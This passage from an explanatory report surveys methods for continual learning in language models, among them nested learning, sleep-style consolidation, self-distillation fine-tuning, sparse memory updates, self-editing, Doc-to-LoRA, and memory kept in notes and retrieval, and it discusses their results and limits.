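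Hope is still weaker than a transformer at exact recall. On six tests of recalling information from a given text, the transformer averaged 47.2%, Hope 40.4% and Titans 38.3%, so Hope closed about a quarter of the gap between Titans and the transformer. In a search for one item among several similar ones in 16,000 tokens, Hope scored 14.8% and the transformer 61.4%. Hope-Attention did about as well as the transformer on that test and scored within about three points of it on most of the other searches.

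### Several tasks in sequence

Developers can also convert an existing model. Behrouz and colleagues took Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, put their MLP layers on different update schedules and trained them on 15 billion more tokens. The layers start from their pretrained weights, and a small learning rate keeps them close to those values. The researchers mainly compared the converted models with the same models given the same extra training but with ordinary layers, so the additional text cannot explain the difference.

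The first tests were class-incremental, meaning that new categories arrive over time and the model has to keep distinguishing the old ones as well. One dataset has 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, another has 77 kinds of question to a bank, and the third has 70 topics from Wikipedia. Hope was the most accurate on all three, ahead of a method that protects the weights most important for earlier tasks, a method that uses a separate learner outside the model, and in-context learning. These tasks are fairly narrow, since the model only has to label a short text.

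A harder test used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages in which the models had little prior ability. The model received learning material for each language and then translated phrases into English. When it learned only one language, every version of Hope did at least about as well as in-context learning. When it learned both in sequence, the in-context learning baseline fell almost to its score without any material. Each additional memory level improved Hope's scores, and the version with three extra levels nearly matched in-context learning's scores on one language at a time.

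This is the paper's best evidence on continual learning, because the model had to keep one substantial skill while acquiring another. But the test used only two languages, and Byrnes's concern was about errors that build up over many rounds. The test also measures only retention, not whether learning Manchu made Kalamang easier, which is the kind of transfer Lampinen regards as the larger problem.

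Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), said the approach was meant to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The paper's experiments support its more modest conclusion that forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to discard some information to make room for more.

### Sleep: moving knowledge into unused weights

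In the three-layer example, all the layers update at token 65,536. In *Language Models Need Sleep* (June 2026), Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues point out that forgetting can happen at such moments, since no layer keeps its older state. They also argue that the chain only postpones forgetting, because its capacity is fixed. They therefore add periods in which the model takes in no new text and consolidates what it already has.

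Consolidation takes place whenever a layer is due for an update, and it has three steps:

1. The system computes the layer's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It switches on a small set of unused weights, called an expert, in the next slower layer. It trains only this expert, until the model with the updated fast layer behaves like the model before the update.
3. It applies the update and clears any experts that the faster layer had itself collected.

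Step 2 is a form of distillation in which the student is larger than the teacher. The slower layer's existing weights stay frozen, so training cannot overwrite them. In the example, the middle layer receives eight experts, one for each update of the fast layer, before it passes their content to the slow layer.

No outside data is available during sleep, so the model trains on text it generates itself. The new weights maximise

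$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\,r(y)\,] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\,D(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}})\,]$$

where $y$ is text written by the student, $D$ measures how far the two models' probabilities for each token differ, and $\alpha$ now sets the balance between the two goals. The reward $r$ is for continuing a passage as the teacher did. Behrouz and colleagues added it because a student trained only to match probabilities had the knowledge but made poor use of it.

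The reward has one part for meaning and one for wording. Suppose the teacher wrote "The museum opened in 1916" and the student writes "The museum opened in 1961". If every word is one token, four of the five match, so the score for wording is 0.8. The score for meaning is 0, because the date is wrong. Rewarding wording alone would give this serious mistake a high score.

The slowest layer has no slower layer to pass its experts to, so they accumulate. The paper suggests building spare weights into the model from the start and leaving them switched off until needed. The experiments used five small blocks of extra weights. A system that ran for years would need a much larger reserve, or would eventually have to overwrite something.

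### Dreaming and its results

After consolidation, the model enters a "dreaming" stage, in which it generates practice material and learns from it. This stage builds on SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data. While the model generates a dream, the system also activates a randomly chosen expert to mix in knowledge from an unrelated subject. The system keeps the dreams that score highest on a gradient-based measure of usefulness, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy does better on a given task, the dream it was trained on earns a reward. The method therefore needs a task that can be scored, as TTT-Discover does.

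The main test of learning new facts used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model trained on the passages and then answered without seeing them, so the answers had to come from its weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on one passage and after training on 200 together.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
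| Fine-tuning without dreams | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, two memory levels | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

The best version of sleep beat SEAL by 2.2 points on one passage and by 3.0 on 200. Most of the improvement over the unchanged model came from dreaming, the part that builds on SEAL. Removing it lowered the scores by 13.2 and 10.0 points, respectively. Going from two memory levels to four added 0.8 points with one passage and 1.9 with 200, which is consistent with extra levels helping more when there is more to remember, though the differences are small. The model learned the 200 passages in a single training run, so it had less opportunity to forget than if it had learned them one day at a time.

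In another test, the model saw a few solved examples of an abstract puzzle and had to work out the rule. Sleep succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 72.5% for SEAL. The researchers had filtered out puzzles that the billion-weight model could not solve under standard settings, which left 11 for training and 8 for the test. With five dreams per test puzzle, there were 40 attempts, so the difference is 32 successes against 29, which is too small to show that one method is better.

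Behrouz and colleagues repeated the test with Manchu and Kalamang. The version with three consolidation stages nearly matched its results on single languages, while ordinary fine-tuning did worse than in-context learning on at least one of the two. Google Research presented the work in October 2026 and reported close to zero loss from learning languages in sequence, according to IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the post.

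Consolidation also improved mathematical reasoning. On problems from a 2024 American competition, it raised an 8-billion-weight model's score from 73.8% to 79.2%, while the best alternative reached 76.6%. Without the newly activated weights, the score was 78.2%, so the extra capacity contributed about a point. This result shows that the training procedure is useful, but it does not test whether a model can keep learning without forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a quarter as much compute for the same number of steps, but it needed about four times as long to reach the same mathematics scores.

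### Sleep without changing the weights

Other researchers use "sleep" to mean something different. Turing Post's *Continual Learning Is Back, and It’s About to Put Models to Sleep* notes that a paper from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Maryland on whether language models need sleep came out on 25 May 2026, eight days before Google's paper arguing that they do. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) tested a kind of sleep that improves a model's use of its context window without changing its weights.

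Their model pauses after each window of text and processes that window again. Each extra pass computes new keys, which a learned gate $g$ blends with the stored ones:

$$K \leftarrow (1-g)\,K_{\text{new}} + g\,K$$

The values change in the same way. Because the window is already complete, each token can also use information from the tokens after it. The extra passes are trained only to improve predictions in later windows, so the model learns to store text in a form that will be useful for those predictions.

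Lee and colleagues trained models with up to 1.2 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens. On unfamiliar code, a model without sleep needed 16,000 tokens of context to reach a given loss. A model with one extra pass reached the same loss with about 7,600 tokens (2.10 times fewer), and a model with three extra passes with about 6,700 (2.39 times fewer), so most of the benefit came from the first extra pass. In the first window, before any sleep, the models with extra passes did worse than the model without sleep. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models with extra passes rely less on memorised knowledge and more on recent text.

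Training with $N$ passes in total takes about $N$ times as much computation. Text generation slows down much less. With 128,000 tokens of context, it took under 3% longer with one extra pass and 8% longer with three.

This makes learning within a session more efficient, which helps when a user can give only a few examples, but nothing carries over to the next session.

### An old idea and a partial remedy

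Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer in January 2026 that nested learning was not a breakthrough. Liu said the idea "was already around" and that the researchers were probably just making the model forget "a little bit less".

The paper's own references support the first point, tracing networks that modify their own learning to 1993. An old idea can still lead to progress if someone makes it work in larger models, so the size of the effect matters more than the idea's age. Liu's description of the effect fits the evidence fairly well. Hope forgot less than the alternatives on three labelling tasks and one pair of languages. A partial gain like this would count as granular progress if later work adds to it. The sleep paper builds on both Hope and SEAL, but its gain over SEAL on SQuAD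 was only two to three points.

Ali Behrouz, the lead author of both Google papers, is cautious too. When an investor asked how far nested learning had come towards continual learning, Behrouz replied that it might be enough, "but I doubt that". The roboticist Chris Paxton pointed out that Hope, with 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, is tiny compared with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which has an estimated trillion. The converted Llama models have up to 8 billion, still far fewer than Gemini.

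Liu also listed problems that nested learning leaves open. People still prepare the training data, and the algorithm needs careful rules about which parts of the model to update and when. In the continuum memory system, the developer fixes this schedule in advance, so even an urgent correction waits until the end of the chunk. Dreaming reduces the dependence on prepared data, but someone still has to provide the task and its score. Liu expects a human-level learner to collect its own data from new experience, work out what problem it faces and add the solution to what it knows. Several learning systems in one model could also make it harder to control, because its developers may not be able to tell which system caused a mistake.

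## Continual fine-tuning without forgetting

Hope and its sleep phase require changes to a model's design. Developers can also keep training an ordinary released model on new data or experience, which is called continual fine-tuning. The weight changes persist, unlike those in most test-time training, but the model may forget what it knew before. In 2025 and 2026 researchers tried four remedies: training a model on its own outputs, changing only a few weights, having the model write its own training material, and predicting the weight change without any gradient steps.

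### Copying someone else's answers

The standard method is supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects prompts $x$, each with a good answer $y^*$ from a person or a stronger model, and minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

This is the ordinary next-token loss, computed only on the answer, and nothing in it protects older abilities.

Where the training answers come from can make the damage worse. A demonstration shows the skill the developer wants to teach, but it also carries its author's wording, length and format, and training pushes the model to copy all of it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on medical answers that left out the reasoning. The model's average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and its accuracy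 on medical questions, the task it was being trained on, fell from 31.2% to 23.5%.

### How far the model moves

Reinforcement learning avoids this copying because the model trains on answers it has written itself. Researchers call this on-policy training, and they call training on text from elsewhere off-policy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. They trained dozens of versions with different settings on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested them on six general benchmarks. As the reinforcement-learning versions improved on the new task, their benchmark scores hardly changed. Supervised versions that scored as well on the new task lost much more on the benchmarks, especially after training on mathematics.

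The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict the loss. The best one was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one, measured on prompts from the new task. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the original model's probability for answer $y$, and $q(y)$ is the fine-tuned model's. Suppose the original model answers a yes-or-no question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. If fine-tuning changes this to 70% and 30%, the divergence is $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.3)$, or about 0.03. If fine-tuning reverses the original percentages, the divergence is about 0.83. The second change is six times as large in percentage points, but its divergence is more than 30 times as large.

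In a toy task, a small network learned to tell even digits from odd ones and gradually forgot how to recognise clothes. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. A developer can compute KL divergence during training without a test for every old ability.

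Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because it only reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a model says "It opened in 1916" 40% of the time, "1916" 10% and "In 1961" 50%. Rewarding both correct answers moves the model towards 80%, 20% and 0%, which preserves its preference for full sentences. Supervised training on demonstrations that all read "1916" moves it towards 0%, 100% and 0%. Both resulting models always answer correctly, but the second is much further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest model that is always correct. Their proof uses the divergence with the two models swapped, which is 0.69 for the first change and 2.30 for the second.

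Further tests suggest that the source of the answers matters more than the algorithm. In the toy task, supervised training on correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also credits on-policy data, but reports that the data must be fairly fresh. A model trained only on answers from its initial version forgot severely, and generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting.

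Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and it can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces. If the model never answers 1916, that answer can't be rewarded. It is also unclear why a large shift on the new task harms unrelated abilities.

### The same model as teacher and student

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' self-distillation fine-tuning keeps the training on-policy but replaces the score with a demonstration. It takes four steps:

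1. The student, which is the model itself, answers a prompt unaided.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, receives the prompt and an expert's demonstration $c$, and computes its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer.
3. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

Training therefore makes $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ resemble $p(y \mid x, c)$, so the model behaves as though it had the demonstration in its context window. The teacher is both competent and close to the original model. In the tool-use task, the model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them with demonstrations. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained directly on the demonstrations.

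The next table gives percentage scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after it learned to answer chemistry questions. Instruction following is one of the six old benchmarks. "Repair" is a second round of training in which the fine-tuned model learns from the original model on general prompts.

| Training | Chemistry | Average of old benchmarks | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 65.5 | 74.3 |
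| Supervised | 66.2 | 53.4 | 35.3 |
| Supervised, then repair | 66.0 | 60.2 | 52.9 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 66.8 |

Self-distillation lowered scores by one point on average, compared with 12 for supervised fine-tuning, but it still lowered the model's instruction-following score by 7.5 points. When a single model learned chemistry, tool use and medicine in sequence, self-distillation preserved each skill while the model learned the next, whereas under supervised fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training moved on.

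The researchers also used the method to teach the model new facts from Wikipedia articles it had never seen, about natural disasters in 2025. After self-distillation, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning and 91% for a model with the right article in its context window. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, while the supervised model scored 80%.

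Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It depends on the model's ability to learn from a demonstration in context, so it did worse than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion weights but better by four points at 7 billion and seven points at 14 billion. Student models also learned odd patterns, such as opening with "Based on the text" when there was no text. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the method treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete target, which favours learning over stability, and proposes choosing how much of the teacher's information the student learns.

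### Replay without stored data

A language model can also produce its own material for replay. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, froze a copy of the model before each round of fine-tuning and sampled text from it. They then trained the model on the new data while penalising any change in its predictions on the sampled text:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, D(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

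A tiny model learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. It lost each skill when it learned the next, but self-generated replay prevented this. The method also worked on a released one-billion-weight Llama model, which learned Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The original training data was not public, but the model wrote plausible replacements when given only a start-of-text marker. The penalty removed almost all the forgetting on three knowledge tests.

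This removes the need to store old data, which was half of Lin and colleagues' objection to replay. But a model that has learned more still needs more rehearsal, and a random sample may miss rare knowledge.

### A gentler setting

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that avoiding forgetting requires on-policy data. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had chosen each method's training settings by its score on the new task, which favours aggressive training. Joshi and colleagues repeated the tool-use experiment with a lower learning rate and fewer examples per gradient step. Supervised fine-tuning then scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, or one question on a 97-question test, but 9.27 points higher on old abilities. With gentle settings, a model fine-tuned this way on chemistry and then on tool use kept both skills about as well as with self-distillation.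 In one of the experiments from *Retaining by Doing*, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning with essentially no forgetting.

Some of self-distillation's reported advantage therefore came from a badly tuned baseline. Self-distillation still worked across a wider range of settings, which is useful when a developer can't test every old ability. However, it could also cause a lot of forgetting if the developer chose settings by new-task scores alone. The comparison in *RL's Razor* is less open to this criticism because it used the best trade-offs from many settings. But its lowest learning rate for supervised training was 0.00001, and a lower one might have done better.

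Marek and colleagues found that halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to learn the same material. With replay, they could use a high learning rate without much forgetting.

### Changing fewer weights

The most common way to train fewer weights is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to the original:

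$$W' = W + \alpha B A$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W$ has almost 17 million weights. If the rank $r$, the narrow dimension of $A$ and $B$, is 8, those two matrices together have about 65,000 weights, or 0.4% as many. The resulting file, called an adapter, takes little storage space and is easy to remove.

But training only a small number of weights doesn't isolate a new fact from old ones. The product $BA$ can change every entry of $W$, and it applies to every input. In Lin and colleagues' test with 1,000 trivia facts, LoRA reduced the model's score on older general-knowledge questions by 71%, compared with 89% for full fine-tuning. Earlier work had found that LoRA learns and forgets less than full fine-tuning, but in one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, it learned less and forgot more.

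Lin and colleagues proposed sparse memory fine-tuning, which uses the memory layers that Berges and colleagues had scaled up, here with a million slots. Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, so updating every slot that a fact uses still causes forgetting. The method therefore looks for slots specific to the fact:

1. The model processes a batch of paraphrases of the fact, and the system counts how often it uses each slot.
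2. The system compares these counts with slot use on 1,000 batches of ordinary web text.
3. A gradient step changes the 500 slots with the highest scores and nothing else.

The score comes from document search, where it identifies words that are frequent in one document but rare in others:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j} \ln \frac{N + 1}{n_i + 1}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of times the new batch uses slot $i$, $N$ is the number of web-text batches, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose slot P accounts for 4% of the slot uses in the new batch and is used in 900 of the 1,000 web-text batches, while slot Q accounts for 2% and is used in 9. P scores 0.004 and Q scores 0.092, so the method is much more likely to update Q, even though the new batch uses P twice as often.

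With sparse memory fine-tuning, the model learned the new facts as well as it did with the other methods, and its score on old questions fell by only 11%. It also forgot less when it learned from a stream of 1,824 Wikipedia passages. A typical fact involved 100 to 500 memory slots, though updating 25 was enough for some facts.

Lin and colleagues used a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) for the sparse method, so the main comparison is not quite even. They report that the sparse method still forgot less when all the methods used the same optimizer. With the sparse method's optimizer, one LoRA run lost only about a third of its score on old questions, but it also learned fewer of the new facts. The tests covered only facts, which a system can also look up in a database, and Lin and colleagues name coding and reasoning as the harder cases. Most released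 models have no memory layers, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models and also reports little forgetting.

### A model that writes its own lessons

Training on a passage as it stands teaches a model surprisingly little. In SEAL, the method that the sleep phase's dreaming builds on, a model with 7 billion weights first rewrites each passage into better training material, called a self-edit. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, used an inner loop to test self-edits and an outer loop to teach the model to write better ones:

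1. The model reads a passage and lists several implications of it.
2. The system trains a LoRA adapter on the list.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy becomes the self-edit's reward.
4. After trying five self-edits for each of 50 passages, the system trains the model to write more like the best one for each passage.

Two rounds of this gave the results below, as percentages of correct answers on SQuAD. GPT-4.1 was a larger model from OpenAI.

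| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and untrained self-edits | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Self-edits help because they break a passage into separate statements that are each easy to learn. Changing the instruction can help as much as SEAL's training. When the model, before any SEAL training, was asked to rewrite the passage in several ways, accuracy reached 49.4%, above SEAL's 47.0%. Two rounds of SEAL training with that instruction added about six more points, bringing accuracy to 55.6%.

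The outer loop takes a lot of compute. Testing a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to fine-tune and evaluate a whole model to calculate one reward. A round requires 750 of these tests, which take about six hours on two H100 chips.

SEAL also forgets. Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a sequence of passages and updated its weights after each one. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. They had not trained the model to retain anything, and they suggest penalising self-edits that damage earlier knowledge. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but both it and the SEAL paper limit self-edits to training data and settings.

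### Predicting the weight change

Distilling a single document into a model's weights takes a long series of gradient steps. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA trains a second network to predict their result. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, call this second network $H_\phi$. It takes in a document $c$ and produces a LoRA adapter, and its training minimises

$$D\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c) \,\|\, p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

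averaged over many documents and questions. The teacher is the original model with the document in its context window, and the student is the same model with the adapter and no document. Only $\phi$, the weights of the second network, changes during this training. Afterwards, a new document needs a single pass through the second network and no gradient steps.

The main experiments used a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. The next table shows how well it answered questions that require combining facts from a long document, as a share of its performance when the document was in context.

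| Method | Relative performance | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.90 | 40 seconds |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 0.75 | 465 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.86 | 0.2 seconds |

Distillation on the test question is an upper limit, because a real system would not know the question in advance. Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the model's in-context performance on the same kind of short passages that SEAL used.

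For longer texts, Doc-to-LoRA converts each chunk into its own adapter and joins the adapters together. In one test, the Gemma model had to retrieve a four-digit number hidden in a text. Although the second network had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, Gemma could retrieve the number from texts of about 40,000 tokens, five times the length it can normally read. But this version of Doc-to-LoRA had been trained specifically to store such numbers.

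Because the original weights never change, removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. A developer could also save the adapter and reuse it in later sessions. But the main experiments load one document at a time, so they don't test adding a new one every day. Joining the adapters would increase their combined size with each document, and accuracy in the hidden-number test began to decline after about 40 chunks. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that the adapted model treats every question as being about the stored document.

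### Do larger models forget less?

If forgetting became negligible as models grew, developers might need none of these remedies. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises several studies in which larger pretrained networks forgot less. One suggested reason is that larger networks represent different inputs with less overlap. In Palit and colleagues' model, overlap causes interference. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), fine-tuning erased up to 80% of what small models had gained from pretraining, while larger models kept more. Mixing 1% of the pretraining data into the new data reduced forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that larger robot-control models forgot less, although the models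 it compared had no pretraining.

Marek and colleagues attribute the effect to spare capacity. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, and one that is nearly full has to overwrite something to learn more. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Models of the same size forgot more when they were pretrained for longer. Most of these experiments used very small models. Replay reduced forgetting much more than larger size did.

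Results on released models are less encouraging. *RL's Razor* fine-tuned Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on chemistry. The larger models started with better general abilities, but models of every size still forgot a substantial amount when they reached high chemistry scores. In *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), models of every size tested lost 30 to 40 points on their old abilities after five passes of supervised fine-tuning on science questions. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent link between size and forgetting, except that smaller models forgot more on certain abilities. *Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2025) found more forgetting in models with 7 to 8 billion weights than in Microsoft's smaller Phi models, but the models came from different developers, so size may not be the cause.

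Spare capacity may explain part of the disagreement. Developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, though about 20 would make the best use of computing power, so a model's size alone doesn't show how much spare capacity it has. Spare capacity also does little good if the training loss doesn't penalize the loss of old abilities. The method in *Towards Continual Learning*, which restricts weight changes to a limited set of directions, preserved more in larger models, but plain fine-tuning did not. Protective methods therefore seem to work better in larger models and still seem necessary there. The largest models in these comparisons had 32 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that leading labs sell.

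### What to learn, and from whom

In all these experiments, a person had already decided what the model should learn. Reinforcement learning needs a score, self-distillation needs an expert's answer, and SEAL needs a set of questions with known answers. Sparse memory fine-tuning and Doc-to-LoRA need less, but they treat whatever text they receive as true.

A deployed chatbot has no such guidance. When a user says that the museum opened in 1916, the user may be right, mistaken or lying. A request to keep paragraphs short may apply to one grant application or to everything the user writes. Most answers get no reaction at all, which is harder to learn from than a correction, because a user who says nothing may be satisfied or may have given up. Patel's rewritten paragraphs could serve as demonstrations for self-distillation, but Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues leave learning from noisy demonstrations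 and user conversations to future work.

Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions while a passage is still in its context window, which would let SEAL learn from text that comes without questions. But such a test measures only whether the model has absorbed the passage. If the passage gave the wrong year, a self-edit that trained that year into the weights would earn the full reward, and later rounds of training could build on the mistake, as Byrnes fears.

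A system also has to choose which experiences to train on. Lin and colleagues' score selects the slots to change once a batch has arrived, but it doesn't measure whether the batch was worth learning. If a model trained on every conversation, it would learn its users' errors and passing moods, and each update would risk some forgetting. Training on only a few would require judging which lessons will still matter next month, which no model had to do in these experiments.

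## Learning without changing the weights

A language model can also keep its lessons as text, in files outside the weights. Many agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out long tasks, now learn from experience this way. They still have to choose what to keep, and Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains that Claude must make this choice without information about what comes next. But a bad choice does less harm in a file than in the weights, because anyone can correct a wrong date in the file without damaging the model's other knowledge. If such methods turn out to be enough, today's models lack nothing essential, and the first premise of the argument from the papers is false.

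### Notes, skill files and retrieval

The simplest method is a notes file that the software loads into the context window at the start of every session. In the museum example, the agent adds the line "The museum opened in 1916", and the next morning's draft has the right year. When the notes on one subject grow long, the agent can move them into a skill file and leave only a one-line description in the context window. A skill file for grant applications might hold each funder's word limits, phrases the director dislikes and a short program that checks the budget. The agent opens the file only when it has an application to write.

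A model can also use old projects as notes. In February 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball described how Claude Opus 4.6, given a complex new coding task, looks through earlier work on the same computer. It may find, for example, that a dataset needed a non-obvious preparation step two months before. A software engineer learns such things over weeks on the job, and Ball concluded that the lack of continual learning was an easier problem to solve than it had seemed.

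Stronger models get more out of the same notes. In a test on the card game Slay the Spire, memory helped Claude Fable 5 about three times as much as it helped the older Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement of the model. This ratio compares gains, so it doesn't show how well either model played. Developers could also train note-taking directly by giving a model one task, letting it write notes, giving it a second task with only those notes, and rewarding it for success on both. Anthropic also has Claude review its memory to organise it and correct mistakes, a process the company calls dreaming. The dreaming stage in Behrouz and colleagues' sleep method, by contrast, trains weights.

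A model needs retrieval to use a large archive. Software splits the documents into passages and turns each into a vector that represents its meaning. It then turns the user's question into a vector too, and puts the passages with the closest vectors into the context window. Splitting causes errors because it can separate a sentence such as "It opened in 1916" from the name of the museum it describes. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) tested having a model write a sentence or two of background for each passage before the software indexes it. Together with a keyword search, this reduced the share of relevant passages missing from the top 20 results from 5.7% to 2.9%. Re-ranking the results with a second model reduced it further, to 1.9%.

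### Compressing what the model has read

A long task can produce more text than the context window holds. Many agents then summarise the session so far and continue from the summary, which can lose a detail that matters later. Context folding is a more selective method in which the agent opens a separate branch for each subtask and brings back only the outcome. For example, an agent that searched 30 newspaper archives for a founding date would keep the date and its source and drop the pages it had read. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that this reduces the active context by about a factor of ten.

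Cartridges compress the keys and values that attention stores for a text, instead of its words. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of 32 layers stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each with 128 numbers of two bytes:

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes per token}$$

A text of 128,000 tokens therefore takes up about 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's own weights. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, train a much smaller set of keys and values, $Z$, to replace this record. The model first generates practice conversations about pieces $c$ of the documents. Gradient steps then change $Z$, and nothing else, to minimise

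$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,D\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c) \,\|\, p_\theta(y \mid x, Z)\big)\,\big]$$

This is the same kind of distillation as in Doc-to-LoRA, but it produces a cache instead of an adapter. Cartridges matched the performance of models with the full text in context while using 38.6 times less memory. One cartridge let a model with a 128,000-token context window use a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, the language from the Hope experiments.

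The training takes far longer than reading the documents once, so a cartridge is worth training when many people will ask about the same material. A cartridge is also hard to classify as either notes or weights. The model's own weights stay fixed, but gradient steps produce $Z$, which can last from session to session and which a person can't read or correct.

### Prompts that improve with experience

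A prompt is the text that tells a model how to approach a task. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, improve it by trial and error:

1. The system runs a prompt on a few tasks and records the model's reasoning, its use of tools and any error messages.
2. A language model reads the record and rewrites the prompt to prevent the mistakes.
3. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, the system tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool.
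4. The next prompt to improve comes from those in the pool that have the best score on at least one task.

The last step preserves specialised lessons. Suppose prompt A scores 0.9 on one task and 0.2 on another, B scores 0.4 and 0.8, and C scores 0.6 on both. C's average is as high as B's and higher than A's, but the system continues from A and B because each beats C on one task. GEPA beat a standard reinforcement-learning method by up to 20%, with as few as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. Reinforcement learning reduces a failed attempt to a single score, even though an error message may identify the exact cause.

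Repeatedly rewriting a model's notes can make it less accurate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), the paper that introduced ACE, describes a model that kept a growing set of notes on tasks in simulated phone apps and rewrote all of them after each task. At one point the notes held about 18,000 tokens, and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored without notes.

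ACE prevents this collapse by never rewriting all the notes at once. One copy of the model attempts a task, a second works out what went right or wrong, and a third turns the lessons into short separate entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to the notes, along with a count of how often each has helped or misled the model. On the phone-app tasks, ACE raised average accuracy from 42.4% to 57.2% without access to correct answers, though the model could still learn whether its code had run. ACE still depends on reliable feedback, because without it the notes can fill up with false lessons and make the model worse.

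### The case that scale will do the rest

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in August 2025 that language-model systems will learn continually, but not in the way people do. Lambert expects that reasoning models that retrieve the right context will soon be indistinguishable from continual learners, and thinks "more context and more horsepower" will get them there. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Lambert's reply to Patel, calls existing models AGI and argues that the ability Patel describes doesn't matter to the path AI is on. Lambert still expects somebody to solve continual learning eventually, and a new type of AI to come out of it. Transformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz making the more modest claim that models could transform the world even if they never learned continually.

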